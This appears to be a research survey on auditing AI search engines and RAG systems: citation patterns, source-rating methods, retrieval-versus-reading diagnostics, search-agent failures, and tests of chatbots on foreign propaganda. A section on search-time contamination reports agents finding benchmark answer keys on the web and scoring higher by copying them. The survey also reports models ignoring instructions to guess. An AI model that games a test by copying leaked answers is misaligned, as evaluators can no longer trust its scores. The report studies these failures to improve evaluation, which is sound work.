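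Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of the citations, while 59% of the domains appeared only once, and the overall Gini coefficient was 0.68.

The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of the pages, and an AI-text detector classified about 16% of these as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

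The true share may be higher. The detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. But it didn't flag 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same percentage of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. This assumes that all 105 articles were AI-written, which the researchers couldn't confirm.

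The 16% doesn't show that the search engines prefer AI-written text, as some dense retrievers do in paired tests. Showing this would require knowing what share of the suitable pages on the web were AI-written. If that share was also 16%, a search engine with no preference would produce the same result. The audit also didn't check whether the pages were accurate, and an AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong.

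### Political leaning and the ratings behind it

Aral and colleagues also compared the political leaning of sources in AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, using 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025. The overviews linked to significantly fewer left-leaning outlets and to more centrist and right-leaning ones.

Other audits describe AI search as left-leaning. Depending on the provider, Yang classified 14.5% to 26.3% of news citations as left-leaning and 0.3% to 1.2% as right-leaning, with most of the rest in the center. Zhang and colleagues found that the average source was left of center for all six AI search engines and for ordinary Google and Bing. These results are compatible with those of Aral and colleagues, because AI Overviews can cite mostly centrist and left-leaning outlets and still lean less left than ordinary search.

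These measurements depend on who rates the outlets and how. Aral et al. and Zhang et al. both used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose staff judge the leaning and credibility of media outlets. For about half of their ratings, Zhang et al. had only a category, such as left-center, so they used that category's average score.

Yang instead used audience-based scores, calculated from the links shared by 1.5 million Twitter users who had been matched to their voter registrations. An outlet counts as left-leaning if Democrats shared it much more than Republicans did, whatever its articles contain. By this measure, the Russian news site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina are left-leaning because of which Americans shared their links, not because of their place in Russian or Chinese politics.

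A single disputed rating can also change a result. Zhang and colleagues converted the credibility ratings to a scale from −10 to 10, on which Wikipedia scored −0.9. Gemini had the lowest average credibility, and 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia. If Wikipedia had scored 5, Gemini's average would have risen by about 2.4 points. Bing had the highest average, but 28% of its rated results were links to bing.com, which scored 6.3.

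Outlet ratings don't describe the individual articles cited. A left-leaning newspaper may publish a neutral report of an election result, and an outlet with a good record may get a fact wrong.

### Why citations don't reveal what was retrieved

An AI search engine may split a question into several searches, discard some of the pages it finds, and cite only a few of the rest. Suppose a search returns 30 pages, half from large sites and half from small ones, and the model cites five of the large sites and one of the small. An audit would find that 83% of the cited sources were large sites, although the retriever returned equal numbers of each. The same skew could just as well come from the index, the retriever or the choice of which sources to display. Yang therefore doesn't attribute the citation patterns to any one component. Citations may not even show which pages the model used, since models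 also attach them to answers from memory.

Many answers have no citations, and counts of sources leave them out. Zhang and colleagues found that 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited nothing in mid-2025. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, 8.8% of answers cited nothing, and the share was highest for health questions, at about 12%. Answers without citations can also be concentrated in sensitive subjects. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers showed sources 92% of the time in general but only 50% of the time for questions about Covid.

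Even the visible list of sources depends on how researchers collect it. Li and colleagues recorded only the sources displayed when the page loaded, while Allaham and Diakopoulos had their software open the full list.

An operator can avoid these problems by logging every passage the retriever returns and comparing the log with the citations. Outside auditors rarely have such a log. However, Zhang and colleagues note that a few search engines, including Grok, have begun to show some of their intermediate search steps.

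## Telling retrieval failures from reading failures in whole systems

A log of retrieved passages shows whether the search found the right document, but not whether the model used it. Suppose a RAG system answers that Tim Cook runs Apple. The search may have missed the news of John Ternus's appointment, or the model may have received the news and ignored it. Both failures produce the same answer, but the first calls for a better search and the second for a different model or prompt.

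### The same questions under three conditions

Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking each question three times:

- with no passage (the closed-book probe)
- with the passages that the search returned
- with passages known to contain the answer, often called gold or oracle passages

If the system answers "Tim Cook" when given the retrieved passages but "John Ternus" when given the announcement, the search failed. If it answers "Tim Cook" both times, a better search wouldn't have helped. Over many questions, the gain in accuracy from the second condition to the third estimates how much a better search could help.

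*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions that require linking up to four facts from different documents. Average accuracy was 37.2% with no passage and 69.1% with gold passages. It was 80.9% when the models instead retrieved passages themselves, with up to five searches and the option to revise a partial answer as they went.

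The models did better by searching than with the supposedly ideal gold passages, mainly because they reasoned more while searching. With gold passages, GPT-4o answered in about ten tokens and got 56.3% right. When asked to reason step by step over the same passages, it got 78.1% right, close to the 82.0% it reached by searching. Step-by-step reasoning closed about four-fifths of the gap in all three models tested. A fair comparison therefore lets the model reason to the same extent in every condition.

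The researchers also examined the wrong answers to questions that the models couldn't answer closed-book. For 87.3% of them, the retrieved text contained the correct answer. This suggests reading failures, though some may be retrieval failures, because the search can return the answer but miss another fact needed to recognize it. The search had found every required fact for 58.6% of the wrong answers.

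### Correct answers from memory and correct answers lost

Sometimes a model is right although the search failed, or wrong although it knew the answer. The parametric answer rate measures the first case:

parametric answer rate = correct answers when no retrieved passage contains the answer / all questions for which no retrieved passage contains it

The parametric suppression rate measures the second as the share of correct closed-book answers that become wrong after retrieval. It is calculated the same way as Yigit-Sert's parametric override rate.

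The parametric answer rate is usually low. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, tested eight models, all now old, on questions whose top five passages lacked the answer, and told them to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered 0.1% to 6.1% of these questions correctly on Natural Questions and 1.4% to 11.5% on TriviaQA. GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions in each set, so when it ignored the instruction, it was usually guessing.

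Low accuracy on questions whose retrieved passages lack the answer can mean that the passages distracted the model or that it never knew the answers. Closed-book accuracy on the same questions helps distinguish these. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B answered 13 of 130 such questions (10.0%) correctly with no passages but only 5 (3.8%) with them. Telling the model to rely on its own knowledge if the passages didn't help left the rate at 3.8%.

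In other cases the model is following instructions. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from the passages was given three true but off-topic ones. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly closed-book. With ordinary retrieved passages, its accuracy was about six points below its closed-book accuracy, mostly because it also declined when the search had not found the answer. For example, it named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team closed-book but replied "Not enough information" after retrieval. Because answering from memory would be a retrieval bypass under this instruction, a parametric answer rate of zero is the right result.

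The choice of questions also affects how much a model's memory can influence the results. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports closed-book accuracy of 67% on questions based on Wikipedia and close to zero on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of obscure questions that require linking several clues. A model can rarely answer BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory, so retrieved text can rarely make it abandon a correct answer it remembered.

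Astaraki and colleagues measured an average suppression rate of 6.7% on their chemistry questions, with a range from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently the next time. A second closed-book run would show how many losses are due to chance.

### When retrieval lowers accuracy overall

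Retrieval helps overall only if it adds more correct answers than it displaces. Pandey calculated this for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that answered 18.5% of the test questions correctly closed-book. With passages from a dense retriever, it got 8.0% of the other questions right but lost 51.2% of those it had known:

net change = 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 percentage points

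This is the drop in overall accuracy, from 18.5% to about 15.5%, but the formula separates the gain from the loss. If the two percentages stayed the same, retrieval would help on any set of questions where the model already knew less than about 13.5% of the answers. With oracle passages, the gain rose to 14.6% and the loss fell to 41.6%, so overall accuracy rose by 4.2 points.

Pandey concludes that small models mainly fail at using passages, not at finding them, but the test can't fully support this. An oracle passage only had to contain the words of the answer, and Pandey found one for 75.6% of the questions in a collection covering about 2% of English Wikipedia. The dense retriever found the answer's words in its top 20 passages for only 22.9% of the questions. Many oracle passages may therefore have contained those words in an unrelated context, where a model could not be expected to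 use them. The scoring also required an exact match, and accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the score from 14.6% to about 21%.

The same calculation gives a very different result for a large model with a good search. Mistral Large answered 32.3% of the chemistry questions correctly closed-book and 75.3% with repeated searching. It lost about 4.6 points through its suppression rate of 14.1%, but gained about 47.6 through retrieval.

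When the search works well, falling back on the model's memory adds few correct answers. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) compared answers from memory with answers from retrieved text on 2,860 questions. Even under the most lenient scoring, the memory answer was right and the retrieval answer wrong on at most 96 questions (3.4%).

### Agents that search repeatedly

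A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again, so one question may involve dozens of searches. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (August 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave six agents the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. The benchmark has a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and people have marked which of them are sufficient to derive each answer. The researchers could therefore check every search without using a language model as a judge.

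| Agent | Accuracy | Answer-bearing documents found | Median searches | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 12.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 9.8% |

Accuracy rose with the share of answer-bearing documents that agents found, but not with the number of searches they ran. On 366 questions, some agents found at least one of these documents and others found none. The first group answered correctly 73.8% of the time and the second 2.2%. Both groups had the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap. But the agents that search better may also read better, and an agent that already suspects the answer can search for it directly.

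All six agents used the same retriever, so the large differences in what they found came from their queries. One question asked for the official bird of a region that borders part of a neighboring country. GLM 5.1 settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered "Himalayan monal". Kimi K2.6 went through US states one by one, reached Idaho, and correctly answered "mountain bluebird".

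Liu, Zhu and colleagues call a failure a retrieval gap if the agent found no document containing the answer, and a utilization gap if it found one but still failed. A failure caused by a retriever bias that kept the right document out of the results would count as a retrieval gap. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for five agents and 48.0% for Kimi. These shares depend heavily on how a study treats unfinished runs. When the researchers left out runs that ended with no answer, Kimi's share dropped to 24.4% and Tongyi's from 56.9% to 39.0%.

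GPT-4o answered 87.5% of the questions correctly when given the evidence documents directly, which gives an estimate of how well a model could do without having to search. The gap between this score and each agent's score reflects differences in both search and reading, because GPT-4o was not one of the agents.

### Pages that an agent finds but does not open

Liu, Zhu and colleagues counted a document as found once it appeared in the results, where the agent saw only an excerpt. The agents typically opened one to three documents per question, so the answer may have been in a part that the agent never saw. The term "utilization gap" can therefore wrongly suggest that the agent read the evidence and misunderstood it.

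*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) counts these cases separately. An agent had to identify a target paper in 540 questions, using one of two search methods:

| Outcome | Raw search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, target never in the results | 61.7% | 11.9% |
| Wrong, target in the results but not inspected | 12.4% | 51.3% |
| Wrong, target inspected | 8.1% | 12.2% |
| Correct | 17.8% | 24.6% |

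Keyword search nearly eliminated one kind of failure, but accuracy rose by only 6.8 points because the agent usually didn't inspect the papers it had found. This happened in 277 cases, and in 143 of them the agent had run out of room in its context.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly studied how an agent handles an error already in the conversation. They took a wrong answer that the model had given closed-book and inserted it as a hint, such as "My best guess without searching is" followed by the answer. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the hint raised the share of final answers that repeated the error from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron, an open Nvidia model. With the hint, accuracy fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 but rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron.

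The two agents repeated the error for different reasons. In eight of Qwen3.5's ten cases, the page with the correct answer was in the search results, but the agent opened it in only three. In Nemotron's 21 cases, the search never returned the page.

Pagadala and colleagues then intervened at each stage, with 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. They first placed the correct page at the top of the initial search results. The agents still opened a source with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 10.0 for Nemotron, though the Nemotron increase could be due to chance. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy over ordinary searching by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 for Nemotron.

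Nemotron gained less partly because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until the 20-round limit and gave no answer, even though the passage had been in its prompt from the start. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. Its main problem at this stage was failing to stop searching, which neither a better retriever nor better reading would fix.

A larger test without search tools gave four models passages containing the answer, which showed when the model itself failed to correct the error. A confident statement of the earlier wrong answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy from 73.2% to 57.2% but changed the others' by two percentage points or less. When the user instead insisted on the wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, more often because it declined to answer than because it agreed with the user.

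Agents can also answer too readily. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), systems that ran repeated searches attempted 97.9% of the answerable questions but declined only 46.4% of the questions they should have declined.

### When the search finds the answer key

An agent that searches the open web may find the test itself. Many benchmarks are public, and exam-preparation sites and forums repost their questions with the answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three kinds of leak:

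- Benchmark metadata: the results include web addresses that point to the benchmark. Software detects these by matching them against known patterns.
- Question context: a page contains the question's wording or its source text but not the answer. Software finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question.
- Explicit answer: a page contains both the question and the correct answer. A language model judges this, and in one check against human labels it found 83.3% of such cases with no false alarms.

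One study tested Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the model's searches turned up the leaked answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its current answer was correct 19.3% of the time just before it found an explicit leak like this and 79.5% just after. The first figure is low partly because having no answer yet counted as wrong. Finding only the benchmark's address or the question's context didn't consistently help.

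The effect on the total score is smaller than one might expect from these numbers, because the agent would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Excluding the leaked questions would lower its MedMCQA accuracy from 87% to about 85%. The paper puts the inflation at up to 4% on a set of 149 hard questions, but explicit leaks affected only three of them, or 2%. The estimate must therefore include some of the weaker leaks, which may not have caused the higher scores.

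Gemini Deep Research visited web pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so these pages can't have raised its score much. But they make the test useless for judging its research skills, because copying an answer key looks like finding the right sources and reading them carefully. Leaked answers can also make retrieval seem more useful than it is, because they can raise the score with search but not the score without it. Fixed document collections such as BrowseComp-Plus avoid the problem as long as they don't contain the answer key.

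### Chatbots and search engines on foreign propaganda

Outsiders usually can't run the three conditions on a commercial product, but they can compare it with an ordinary search engine. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports such a comparison, which NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question of the second kind asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. In July they put the questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access, and collected the AI summaries that three of the engines display above their results.

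NPR counted an answer as a debunking if it challenged the story from the start, analyzed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It called an answer that did only some of these "muddled" and counted one that did none as a complete failure. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The summaries did so less often, but still more than half the time overall. Google's summaries did much better than Bing's, which usually failed to debunk the stories.

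To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only failures to challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed least often and AI summaries most often, with search engines in between. But a search engine passed if even one relevant link on its first page didn't uncritically repeat the claim. The reader would still have had to pick that link, so the test probably understates the advantage of a chatbot that puts the correction in its first sentence.

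The search results roughly show what the web offered on each story, but not what the chatbots retrieved. AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results did, so the chatbots' lower failure rate probably didn't come from avoiding such sites. Claude cited them more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or its search may have found little else on those stories. Chatbots also cite such sites to expose them. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

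The language of the question may change which sources the search finds. NPR's questions were all in English. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin about a similar petition, DeepSeek cited Russia's state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site. A Mandarin search may have returned worse pages, or the models may have judged the pages less critically. Giving each chatbot the same pages in both languages would separate the two explanations.
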